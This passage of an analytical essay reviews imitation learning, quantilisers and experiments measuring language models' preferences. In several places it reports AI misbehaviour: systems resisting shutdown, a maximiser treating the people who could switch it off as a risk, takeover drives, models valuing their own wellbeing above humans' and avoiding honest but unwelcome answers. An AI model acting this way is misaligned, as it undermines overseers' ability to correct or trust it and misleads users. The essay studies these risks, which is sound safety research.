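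Yudkowsky also argues that imitating a person exactly is harder than outperforming them. A program can beat the Go master Shusaku just by playing better, but to imitate him well enough to fool a scholar, it must reproduce his style and his weaknesses. Taylor and colleagues similarly suspect that imitating an engineer may require a detailed psychological model, which could be much harder than training a system to do the engineering. Developers who want results will therefore be tempted to stop imitating before the copy is accurate. Christiano agrees that perfect imitation would solve the problem of hidden side effects, but considers it implausible. He hopes that a smarter overseer with access to a system's internal workings could detect such side effects.

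Even exact copies of a person might not be safe as a group. Christiano's plan had many simulated people each work for about a day, because developers can't collect enough examples of people working for a month. Yudkowsky imagines a group whose members can each learn algebra in that day, but who together have to invent an advanced method for training neural networks. None of them would understand the method, so none could tell whether the group was using it for good or evil. Christiano agrees that well-meaning people can carry out a harmful process without knowing it. He hopes to combine copies in ways that add ability without adding harmful optimisation, and thinks experiments on simpler tasks could show whether this is possible.

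### How rare errors add up

Suppose an approximate copy of Maria has a 1% chance of doing something harmful each time it makes a decision, and that the chances are independent. The probability that it gets through 1,000 decisions without harm is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000. On average it will do ten harmful things. To keep the total risk over 1,000 decisions down to 1%, the chance per decision has to be about 1 in 100,000. If Maria makes 1,000 decisions in a month, a copy that runs a thousand times faster will make them in about 43 minutes, so a copy that seems reliable in a short test may not stay harmless for an hour.

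The result depends on how errors are distributed. If developers pick one character at random from a hundred, and one of the hundred always does harm, the average risk per decision is also 1%. But the chance of any harm in 1,000 decisions is now 1%, and if it happens, all 1,000 decisions are harmful. The average error rate alone doesn't distinguish an imitator that often makes isolated mistakes from one that occasionally copies the wrong person.

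Errors can also lead to further errors. An imitator learns from situations that Maria got into, and a mistake may put it in one that she would have avoided, where it has no examples to follow. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) cites a 2010 result that if the imitator errs with probability ε in the situations that the human reaches, its expected number of errors over T steps can be as large as about T²ε. For example, with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 over 1,000 steps, an imitator that never recovers from its first mistake will make nearly 50 errors on average, because it has about a 10% chance of making a mistake, and a mistake halfway through causes errors in the remaining 500 steps. Better training reduces the bound to Tε, or 0.1 errors in this example, when mistakes are roughly recoverable.

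### An imitator that asks

Most theoretical work on imitation assumes that the environment restarts, as when a learning driver gets a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator for an environment that never restarts. The human remains available, and the imitator asks for help whenever its plausible models of that human make different predictions.

The imitator begins with a list of possible models of Maria and a starting probability for each. Whenever Maria makes a choice, it updates the probabilities. Before each decision it does the following:

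1. It ranks the models from most to least probable.
2. It keeps every model whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those above it. A smaller α keeps more models and makes the imitator more cautious.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to Maria taking it.
4. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks Maria to decide.

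For example, suppose three models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α is 0.2. The second model stays because 0.3 is more than 0.2 × 0.9. The third drops out because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1. The two remaining models make these predictions:

| Action | First model | Second model | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund project A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fund project B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Falsify the accounts | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
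| Ask Maria | | | 0.2 |

The imitator won't falsify the accounts, because one plausible model rules it out. If the correct model is among those it keeps, the imitator never takes an action on its own more often than Maria would. Otherwise, the action can happen only if the imitator asks Maria and she chooses it. So if Maria would falsify the accounts once in a million decisions, and the imitator asks her 20% of the time, the chance that the accounts are falsified is at most 1.2 in a million.

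Cohen and colleagues prove that the correct model always stays on the list with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the starting probability of that model. They also bound how often the imitator asks. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

the expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

Since the total is finite, the imitator must ask less and less often. A further theorem applies to whole courses of events. It shows that anything extremely unlikely when the human acts stays unlikely when the imitator acts.

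The bounds are very loose. With ten actions, a starting probability of 10% for the correct model and α = 0.001, the first theorem gives a 99% chance of keeping the correct model. But the limit on asking is then about 2.5 trillion, so the imitator could ask at every step for longer than anyone would use it and still stay within the limit. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether the limit can be much improved.

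The imitator did far better in a simulation of a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. There were 531,441 possible models of the travel agent, and clients asked for a recommendation in about 12,000 of 32,768 steps. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked the travel agent for help an average of 487 times, about 4% of the requests, and no client left.

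In that simulation, the correct model was certain to be on the list, and the theorems assume the same. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no computer model will match a real human exactly. They hope that a good approximation would also keep bad events rare, but they don't prove it. If every model on the list makes the same mistake about Maria, the models will agree and the imitator will act without asking her. The method also needs Maria to be there with enough time to answer, which is a problem for a system that makes a month's decisions in an hour.

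### Choosing among human-like actions

An imitator's plans are about as good as the human's. The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser, which is meant to do somewhat better without straying far from human behaviour. It starts with a base distribution, such as the plans Maria might write and how likely she is to write each one. It ranks the plans by a utility function and picks one at random from the top fraction q. A 0.1-quantiliser picks from the best 10%, so its plan is usually about as good as the best of ten attempts by Maria.

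A quantiliser limits harm because it can't choose any plan more than 1/q times as often as Maria would:

probability under the quantiliser ≤ probability under the base distribution / q

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the cost of acting on a random human-like plan, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains. If 1 in 10,000 of Maria's plans is harmful, the limits are these:

| | Greatest risk per decision | Greatest risk over 1,000 independent decisions |
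|---|---|---|
| Imitating Maria | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 0.1-quantiliser | 0.1% | 63% |
| 0.01-quantiliser | 1% | 99.996% |

These are worst cases, in which every harmful plan scores highly. MIRI reports that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the added risk can multiply when harm takes several steps. Suppose a theft takes three steps and Maria would take each one 1% of the time, so that she would complete the theft once in a million times. A 0.1-quantiliser that chooses each step separately might take each one 10% of the time and complete the theft once in a thousand times. If it chose between whole plans instead, the risk would be at most 1 in 100,000. Designers should therefore have it choose whole plans, but long plans that a human might write are harder to model than single actions.

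MIRI also considers the worry that a quantiliser might hand its task to a utility maximiser. The quantiliser will rarely do this if it is very unlikely under the base distribution. That is less reassuring now, because people routinely launch AI agents to do their work, and a faithful model of human behaviour will include launching them.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines when the limit on harm gives a useful guarantee. He splits the true value of an action into the part that the utility function measures and a hidden part that it omits. If the hidden part can only be harmful, quantilising gives the best guarantee of any strategy. But suppose 90% of Maria's plans have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other 10% have a hidden harm of 9. The hidden effects average zero, so her plans look harmless. If the harmful plans score highest on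 the utility function, a 0.1-quantiliser will choose only those and lose 9 every time. Carey shows that only imitation has a guarantee when hidden effects can be good or bad without limit.

He then compared quantilisers with imitation and full optimisation in three simulated tasks, each with a flawed proxy. In one, a program controlled a hopping robot and earned reward for leaning forward. The optimiser made the robot lean so far that it fell over. Quantilisers beat the optimiser in all three tasks. Compared with imitation, a 0.01-quantiliser did much better on the robot task, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse in a driving task and a pinball game. Only pinball met the conditions for the guarantee. The programs learned from a limited number of human games, so they only approximated the quantiliser in the theorem.

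### What people's motives are like

Copying a human means copying motives that don't form a single consistent goal. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) reviews psychological evidence of this, including experiments by Tversky and Kahneman showing that people violate the axioms of utility theory. In a test called "Less Is More", children see a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and receive the tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. Someone who inferred their preferences from their choices would conclude that they want fewer treats. Adults have similar conflicts, as when someone wants a drug and wishes they didn't.

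Wanting and liking depend on different brain processes, and an intervention can suppress one without suppressing the other. A designer who copies what people want may therefore copy compulsions they don't enjoy. Sotala suspects that what people like is a better guide to their values, but calls this a preliminary conjecture.

Some motives switch off when a need is met. A thirsty person drinks until they are no longer thirsty and then does something else. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but when they are short of salt they start to want it, even before they have tasted it in that state. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, attributes such drives to natural selection. An animal that dislikes bitter berries avoids being poisoned by them, so the dislike prevents a harmful behaviour that natural selection would otherwise eliminate by killing the animal. Heylighen draws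 on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who described achieving a goal as keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits.

The salt experiments concern a bodily need in rats, so they are weak evidence about human ambition. A wish for status may never be satisfied, because gaining status means ranking above other people, who may want the same thing. Heylighen counts self-preservation, dominance and competition for resources among the drives behind stories of AI takeover. An accurate copy of a person would have all three to some degree.

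### Many motives or one function

A designer could leave these motives as they are or compress them into one utility function. Suppose the designer gives Maria's copy this function:

utility = min(food, 1) + min(company, 1) + 0.01 × status

Food and company count only up to one unit each, and status counts for very little. One unit of resources buys one unit of anything. With three units, the copy buys one of each, which looks like a balanced life. With a million units, it still buys one unit of food and one of company, and spends the remaining 999,998 on status. Nearly all the resources go to Maria's least important motive because it is the only one without a limit. The designer may not notice the problem while the copy has only an ordinary person's resources.

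The designer could cap status too, but self-preservation has no natural stopping point for a maximiser. Most people stop adding locks to their doors when the risk seems small, but a maximiser that values its survival gains a little from every further reduction in risk. Once its other wants are satisfied, it has a reason to use all its remaining resources for safety. It may see the people who could switch it off as a risk.

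Leaving the motives alone avoids this, as long as the copy goes on treating "enough" as people do. But its decisions then depend on its state of mind. Sotala gives the example of someone walking alone at night who becomes afraid and starts to see familiar routes as dangerous. An ordinary person who is frightened or angry for an hour can usually do only limited damage, and other people can step in. A copy that thinks a thousand times faster could do about six weeks of thinking in that hour. If it can edit its own program, it could also act on a passing mood by removing the motives that would later have opposed that mood.

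### More power and more time

How a copy behaves under new conditions depends on whose motives it has and how those motives change. Language models learn from millions of people and fictional characters, and even a well-behaved assistant can draw on the wrong ones. When Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about a secret goal, the model continued by naming paperclips as the goal. They consider it very unlikely that the model's later training encouraged this, and think it was drawing on familiar stories about AI. Copying one trusted person avoids mixing motives from many sources but gives that person's faults far more influence.

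People also revise their values when the world changes. American law once held that landowners controlled the air above their land without limit. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala argues that no one could have predicted the decision from a list of existing preferences, because the list would not have included the reasons behind them. An exact copy of a person could make such judgments, but might reach conclusions that the original would not. A copy that runs a thousand times faster than a human goes through 80 years of experience in about 29 days. It would soon be older than almost any human has ever been, and we have no evidence about what happens to a person's values over several centuries.

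Evidence about how humans use power is similarly limited, since, as Cohen and Hutter observe, no human has ever gained total control over humanity. They add that very few people with such control would accept human extinction. They conclude that an imitator that took control and let humanity die out would be imitating humans very poorly, and that advanced imitators will probably not do this.

The argument is strongest for a system that faces situations like those in its training examples and has about as much power as the people in them. It is weaker for a million fast copies working together, because no person has ever been in that position. Perhaps nobody has taken over the world only because nobody has had the means. The argument also covers only extinction. A copy of an ambitious person might keep everyone alive but rule them forever. Few people would call that a good imitation of a trusted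 adviser, but it would not be out of character for a human.

### Are human-like goals safer than alien ones?

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* argues that if humans are able to bring about a good future, then sufficiently human-like machines probably are too, and if humans can't, we are in trouble whatever we build. This shows that human-like motives are compatible with a good outcome, which nobody can say of an arbitrary set of motives, but it doesn't show that a good outcome is likely. Humans have so far shared power with others who could resist them, and a single copy of a human might not have to. The essay also notes that nobody yet knows how to program the social motives it relies on.

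Human-like motives also make an AI's behavior easier to predict. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith says that the stranger an AI's motives are, the harder it is for humans to foresee how it will act in a new situation. If Maria's copy refuses to steal from a hospital, we can guess that it will also refuse to steal from a school. A machine with unfamiliar motives might refuse to steal from the hospital because of some detail unrelated to theft, and still steal from the school.

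But Carlsmith also accepts, for the sake of argument, that extreme optimisation of any long-term goal that isn't exactly right leads to a nearly worthless world, whether the goal is alien or a slightly flawed human one. If that is right, making a maximiser's goals more human-like helps little unless it makes them almost perfect. A copy that keeps its motives limited and varied would be less exposed to this problem because it would not be maximising one thing.

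Being human-like can even make a machine less safe. Designers want a machine that lets them switch it off or change its goals, but people, as Carlsmith notes, generally resist being killed or brainwashed. Heylighen argues that language models have no such resistance of their own, because they don't have to keep themselves alive as organisms do, and their goals come from their users. But he also says that they absorb human values from the text they learn from, and it is hard to see why they would absorb kindness but not the wish to survive. A model that predicts what a person would do when threatened with death will predict resistance, whether or not the model has anything to lose. Carlsmith mentions cases in which AI systems have resisted shutdown, and thinks a learned drive for survival is one possible explanation.

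Carlsmith would rather have AI systems that follow instructions safely than ones whose long-term goals we could trust without supervision. He thinks the most important thing is that a system refuses to deceive people, seize power or otherwise go rogue when it has the chance. It need not refuse for human reasons, much as an image classifier can be reliable enough without seeing pictures as we do. He admits that a system with long-term goals may look for a harmful plan that its refusals don't quite cover, and he thinks relying on strange motives in machines smarter than we are is extremely dangerous.

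If an AI's unwanted motives are satiable, its developers may be able to deal with them more easily. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving an AI some of what it wants, as long as nobody has caught it behaving dangerously and doing so doesn't make it less useful or more ambitious. For example, developers could give a high score to an AI that wants one, which takes almost no resources. This removes a reason to cheat or rebel if the score is all the AI wants. An AI with the status motive in Maria's function would still have a use for the rest of the world's resources, even if the developers met all its other wants.

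## Measuring the preferences of language models trained on human text

To find out whether a trained system has a utility function, researchers can offer it choices, look for a function that fits what it picks, and check whether that function predicts further choices. They can then check whether the system also acts on the function in tasks other than answering questions about preferences. Language models are a natural test case because they first learn by imitating human writing and may have picked up human motives from it.

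### From choices to utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured the preferences of 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". Because the order of the options can affect the answer, they asked each question in both orders and counted how often the model chose each outcome.

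They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the language model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose the parrot has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.36, and a kayak has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.64. The means differ by 0.6 and the square root is 1, so the model should choose the parrot with probability Φ(0.6), or about 73%. If both variances were four times as large, the square root would be 2 and the probability would fall to Φ(0.3), or about 62%.

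The fit also predicts choices for untested pairs. If a horse has a mean of −0.5 and a variance of 0.64, the model should choose the parrot over the horse 90% of the time. If many such predictions come true, a single ranking explains the choices well.

Forced-choice questions can obscure a model's preferences. A model that always answers "A" will choose each outcome half the time when the outcomes are presented in both orders, which looks like indifference. A model that finds two outcomes incomparable still has to pick one. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign that preferences are becoming complete, but an experimenter can't detect a preferential gap from a forced choice alone. The experimenter also has to improve one of the outcomes slightly and ask again.

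### What changed with scale

Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes in the largest models. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cyclic. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately. Linear models could estimate the utilities from a language model's internal activations, and did so better for larger language models, which suggests that the utilities correspond to something the language model computes.

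Larger models also followed the expected utility formula more closely. The researchers compared a model's utility for a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the average utility of its prizes. The gap was smaller for larger models, even when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average utility of the individual candidates winning.

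The test closest to ordinary behaviour used open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the ranking fitted to "A" or "B" answers carries over to free text. But the model is answering a question about what it would choose, so the result is weak evidence of how it would carry out a task.

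Some of the preferences would matter a great deal if models acted on them. Larger models were less willing to accept futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, though Mazeika and colleagues stress that this doesn't show that present models resist such changes. They propose a research programme, utility engineering, to measure models' utilities and then change them directly. In a first attempt, they retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members had profiles drawn from US census data. This reduced the model's political bias, and the change carried over to new scenarios.

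### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika and colleagues also worked out how much of one good a model would trade for another. For each good, such as lives saved in a particular country, they fitted the curve

U(N) = a · ln N + b

where N is the quantity. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. The same model may deny such preferences if someone asks about them directly.

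These rates depend heavily on how much the model responds to the number of lives. Suppose two countries have the same slope, a = 0.25, and their values of b differ by 0.58. One life in the favoured country is then worth about 10 in the other, because 0.25 × ln 10 ≈ 0.58. If a were 1, the same difference in b would give an exchange rate of about 1.8. A model can therefore have an extreme exchange rate because it strongly favours one country, or because it slightly favours that country and its choices depend little on how many people die.

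In the first case of this example, if every outcome had a variance of 0.5, the model would choose one life in the favoured country over one in the other 72% of the time. An impartial model would choose each half the time, so this is a real bias, but it is less dramatic than "ten to one" suggests. Insensitivity to numbers would also be a serious fault in a model used to allocate rescue teams.

### Preferred outcomes as incentives

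People usually work harder for something they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do. They first repeated the forced-choice method with seven models and four kinds of outcome: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting various policies. The 28 resulting fits predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889, so these models had rankings about as coherent as the earlier work would lead us to expect.

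They then entered each model in an imaginary writing competition. The tasks were essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models judged each pair of entries without seeing the outcomes. The researchers ran similar contests with other differences between the prompts:

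| First prompt | Second prompt | Contests won by the first, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to make an effort | Does not | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Sponsor will fund a harmful cause | No sponsor | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Larger gaps in utility didn't help either. The result on essays was similar when the models could reason before writing.

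The models did no better when a highly ranked outcome was at stake than when no outcome was stated, even if the outcome was saving 1,000 people. They were capable of better work, because urging them to try harder improved it. An agent that cared about those people should have made that extra effort. The fitted utilities therefore can't be defended by saying that the models don't mind effort and so do their best for any good outcome, whether they rank it high or low.

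The models' entries for harmful causes were worse even after Zhou and Ackerman excluded outright refusals, which shows that a consequence can affect the quality of a model's work. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid these causes, so the effect may come from that training and not from the model's ranking of outcomes. The effect also weakens the argument that the models ignored the prizes because they didn't believe the sponsor was real.

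Zhou and Ackerman conclude that an alarming ranking is not necessarily a safety problem. That seems right for the effort models put into writing, but a ranking could still matter when a model gives advice or chooses between actions. They cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment left out the newest frontier models because of the cost.

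### Varying one property of an outcome

A ranking of unrelated outcomes might fit a language model's answers without reflecting any stable reasons for them. To test this, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three progressively better and three progressively worse versions of each, forming a seven-rung ladder. One ladder runs from a person feeling faint contentment for ten minutes to a person feeling the most intense happiness of their life.

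When the models compared two rungs of the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. The researchers then had the models compare every rung with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. If a model's preferences are coherent, improving an outcome should never make the model less likely to choose it over the same alternative. On average, only 59.5% of the seven-rung sequences passed this test. *Incoherent Values?*, a summary by MINT, the lab that ran the study, gives the example of GLM-4.5, which compared rungs on a ladder of human happiness with saving an alligator's life. At two points on the ladder, greater happiness made the model less likely to choose the human over the alligator.

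Such a reversal can form a cycle. Suppose a model prefers rung 4 to rung 3, rung 3 to the alligator, and the alligator to rung 4. These preferences would expose it to a money pump.

The table shows how often the sequences passed, with and without reasoning before the answer:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
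| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped every model in the table except GLM-4.5. Size had no consistent effect, since GPT-5.4 Mini beat the larger GPT-5.4 in both conditions. Ajayi and colleagues see this as evidence against the claim that coherence emerges with scale. But they note that developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

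Much of the disagreement with Mazeika and colleagues comes from ladders being a harder test than random triples. A random triple might contain a parrot, a war and a tax reform, which are easy to keep in order if the model values them very differently. Neighbouring rungs on a ladder differ only a little, and one reversal fails the whole ladder. If each of the six steps between rungs independently had a 92% chance of going the right way, the model would still fail about 39% of the ladder tests.

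The strict test can also be too lenient, because ties count as passes. A model that chooses the human over the alligator on every rung passes without responding to the amount of happiness. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but it was the least likely to show a statistically significant trend from one end of a ladder to the other, and its average curve was nearly flat. Some of its apparent coherence may therefore come from comparisons in which the property made no difference to its choice.

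Pass rates were lowest for personal freedom and religion and highest for life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that on contested subjects, models reproduce the disagreements in their training data. But religion had only one ladder, personal freedom three, and life and species four, so the choice of outcomes may explain the difference.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (August 2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues argued that most earlier studies of models had measured only stated preferences, because the models' answers had no consequences. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start the one they chose.

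One experiment had models choose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting numbers to Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues or metaphors. When tedious and creative tasks required the same length of output, the models usually chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones, so a general preference for writing less can't explain the difference. This aversion to tedium was stronger in more capable models. The trend was clear among the nine models that always reason before answering, but it could be due to chance among the nine that did not reason.

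In another experiment, each model chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from the website Quora. The researchers wrote the rest, which they called leisure questions, to elicit the sort of text models produce when told to write whatever they like. Nearly every model preferred leisure questions to every other category, and requests to explain a concept or fix a problem came next. Requests for ethical judgments and product recommendations ranked low for all 20 models.

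The preference for leisure questions may show only that a model tends to choose answers it would be likely to write anyway. Language models also helped write the leisure questions, while members of the public wrote the real ones. Wang and colleagues found that models prefer well-written questions, so some of the apparent preference for leisure may be a preference for better writing.

The models also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. Having an unwelcome answer lowered a question's rating by 310 points on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players. With that gap, the models would choose the question only about 14% of the time over an otherwise similar one without an unwelcome answer. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, since the model avoids the subject instead of flattering the user. The models themselves labelled which questions had unwelcome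 answers, and their labels differed somewhat.

Wang and colleagues confirmed that cycles become rarer as models become more capable, at least for the Quora questions. For a set of professional tasks, the trend weakened and was no longer statistically significant once they excluded models that strongly favoured the first or second option. They think those models belong in the analysis because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is true of the model's behaviour, but the cause matters when inferring a utility function. Asking in both orders and averaging the answers can cancel out a bias towards the first option, but it can't remove a cycle in the underlying preferences. Mazeika and colleagues swap the order and combine the answers, so the two studies measure slightly different kinds of coherence.

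Making models do the task they choose is an improvement, but the choice matters to them only if they care which task they do. The results show consistent tendencies to choose some tasks over others, which is all that Wang and colleagues mean by preferences. They don't conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's findings, because a model can reliably choose writing crossword clues over sorting words without working any harder for the chance to write them.

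### Costs inferred from decisions

A choice between two certain outcomes shows how a model ranks them, but most real decisions also depend on what the model believes. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, separated preferences from beliefs in medical diagnosis. They gave four models descriptions of patients and asked each for the probability of a disease. Separately, they asked it to diagnose the patient as ill or healthy, or to defer the decision. They then looked for the utilities of a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral that best explained its decisions.

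Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% chance of being ill. A false alarm costs 1, a missed illness 5 and a deferral 0.5. The expected costs are

Diagnose as ill: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

Diagnose as healthy: 0.2 × 5 = 1.0

Defer: 0.5

The model should defer. If the penalty for deferring were 0.9 instead, it should diagnose the patient as ill. Researchers can estimate the ratios between the penalties from many such decisions and the model's stated probabilities.

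Yamin and colleagues also asked the models what costs they would use. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the model's probabilities, led to the model's actual decision. For the last column, the decision prompt included the probability the model had given earlier.

| Model | Reported costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, probability in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
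| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to match these decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time on some tasks, which any very low cost of deferral explains. Even so, a model that explained its own decisions well should have done better than 24%, so a designer can't find out what a model is optimising just by asking it.

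Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use, with only partial success. The models' fitted costs usually moved towards the target, but often stopped short or went too far, and sometimes moved the wrong way. With high reasoning, GPT-5's fitted costs moved the wrong way in 12.5% of cases. Fitted costs still helped predict how much a prompt would improve a model's decisions. Predictions that assumed the model would adopt the requested costs had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvement. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the predictions used the costs implied by the model's later decisions.

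Putting a probability in the prompt revealed a more basic problem. In expected utility theory, new information changes an agent's beliefs but not its utility function. Here it also changed the fitted costs, and the models behaved as if deferring had a higher cost. A utility function measured with one prompt may therefore not describe the same model under another.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that models' financial choices were similarly consistent in some ways and unstable in others. They had twelve models choose between investments with different average returns and levels of risk. All twelve were risk averse, though to different degrees, and their choices were almost perfectly transitive. But how strongly a model favoured an option could change when the option was moved within the list, or when a third investment was added that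 was clearly worse than one of the others. If a model chooses A over B with odds of 3 to 2, adding a bad option C should leave those odds unchanged. These changes rarely affected which investment a model preferred, except when two were nearly equal.

A model's ranking of options can stay the same while the differences between its fitted utilities change with the wording of the question or the set of options offered. This makes the utilities less reliable for predicting the model's choices under uncertainty.

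### Preferences in system cards

*Task Preferences* summarises part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document in which Anthropic describes how it tested the model. As part of a welfare assessment, Anthropic had models choose between pairs drawn from 3,600 artificial tasks. How helpful, harmless and difficult a task seemed were the best predictors of whether a model would choose it. Mythos Preview favoured difficult tasks more than any other model tested, and it was the first to show a statistically significant preference for tasks that gave it more autonomy.

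Section 5 of the same summary reports that the model's expressed preferences correlated with internal representations of emotion. This is some evidence that the answers reflect more than a choice of words, but it doesn't show that the model feels anything, since a model that predicts what a contented character would say also needs to represent contentment.

Later cards seem to report similar results. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found few surprises in the welfare assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. He has worried more about whether such assessments can be trusted. In *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, he argued that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, had been giving approved answers about its preferences and experiences. If developers train models to sound content, the models' reports will be evidence only of that training. Choices between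 tasks are less vulnerable to this problem than interview answers, but developers could train models' choices too.

### Are the preferences human, and where do they come from?

Some of the measured preferences resemble those of people, who tend to dislike risk, tedious work and giving unwelcome news. People also tend to discount the future hyperbolically, which means that a given delay matters less to them the further away it is. Mazeika and colleagues found that hyperbolic discounting fits models' preferences better as the models get larger. Experiments on people have also found similar effects of irrelevant options.

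But none of this shows that a model's preferences match those of any particular group of people. Wang and colleagues didn't give their tasks to humans, so they can't say how far models differ from us. The models also closely resemble one another. When Wang and colleagues let 20 models each write 20 essays on any subject, another model classified 84% of the essays as contemplative, and the most common themes were memory and attention. They cite Huang and colleagues, who found that models agree on stated values much more than people do. A model that imitates humans in general should reproduce the variety of human tastes, so something has narrowed the range of these models' preferences.

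Mazeika and colleagues suspect that models' utilities converge because different developers pretrain them on much of the same text. Developers also train their models in similar ways to be assistants, which could cause the same convergence. The preference for helpful and harmless tasks fits this second explanation well, since developers reward both qualities.

Aversion to tedium is harder to attribute to a model's training as an assistant. Wang and colleagues call it emergent because developers want models that do dull work willingly. But human writing contains many complaints about dull work, so a model could have learned the attitude by imitation. Wang and colleagues couldn't test this because they had no access to base models, which haven't been trained as assistants.

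Ajayi and colleagues tested the base version of GLM-4.5, which passed 10.1% of the ladder tests, compared with 79.5% for the finished model without reasoning. MINT takes this as strong support for the view that a base model is a mixture of many possible characters, from which later training selects. On this view, the base model's answers are inconsistent because different characters give them.

But a mixture alone can't explain the failures. Suppose half the characters would choose the human over the alligator at rung 3 of the happiness ladder. If every character is coherent, that half would still choose the human at rung 4, and others might too, so the mixture should pass the test. It would fail only if the characters themselves were inconsistent, or if the wording of a rung changed which characters were likely to answer.

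The scoring method may also exaggerate the gap. The researchers counted the finished model's answers, but for the base model they used its probabilities for each option. Counts from a decisive model are often equal on neighbouring rungs, and a tie counts as a pass. Exact ties between probabilities are rare, so a tiny dip is enough to fail. The base model's curves came as close to a steady trend as those of almost any other model, and a rung's position helped to predict the base model's choices on 99% of the ladders. Seven values in random order would be in increasing order only once in 5,040 times, so even 10.1% is far above chance.

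Most likely, this base model had already learned from human text which outcomes people consider better, and later training made its choices more decisive. But one model is weak evidence for a general rule. Later training can also change what a model prefers, as Mazeika and colleagues did with their simulated assembly. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to have whatever degree of risk aversion they chose, and its later choices matched the target closely. To find out how much developers' ordinary training changes preferences, researchers would need to put the same questions to several base models, the assistants built from them and a sample of people, and score all the answers the same way.
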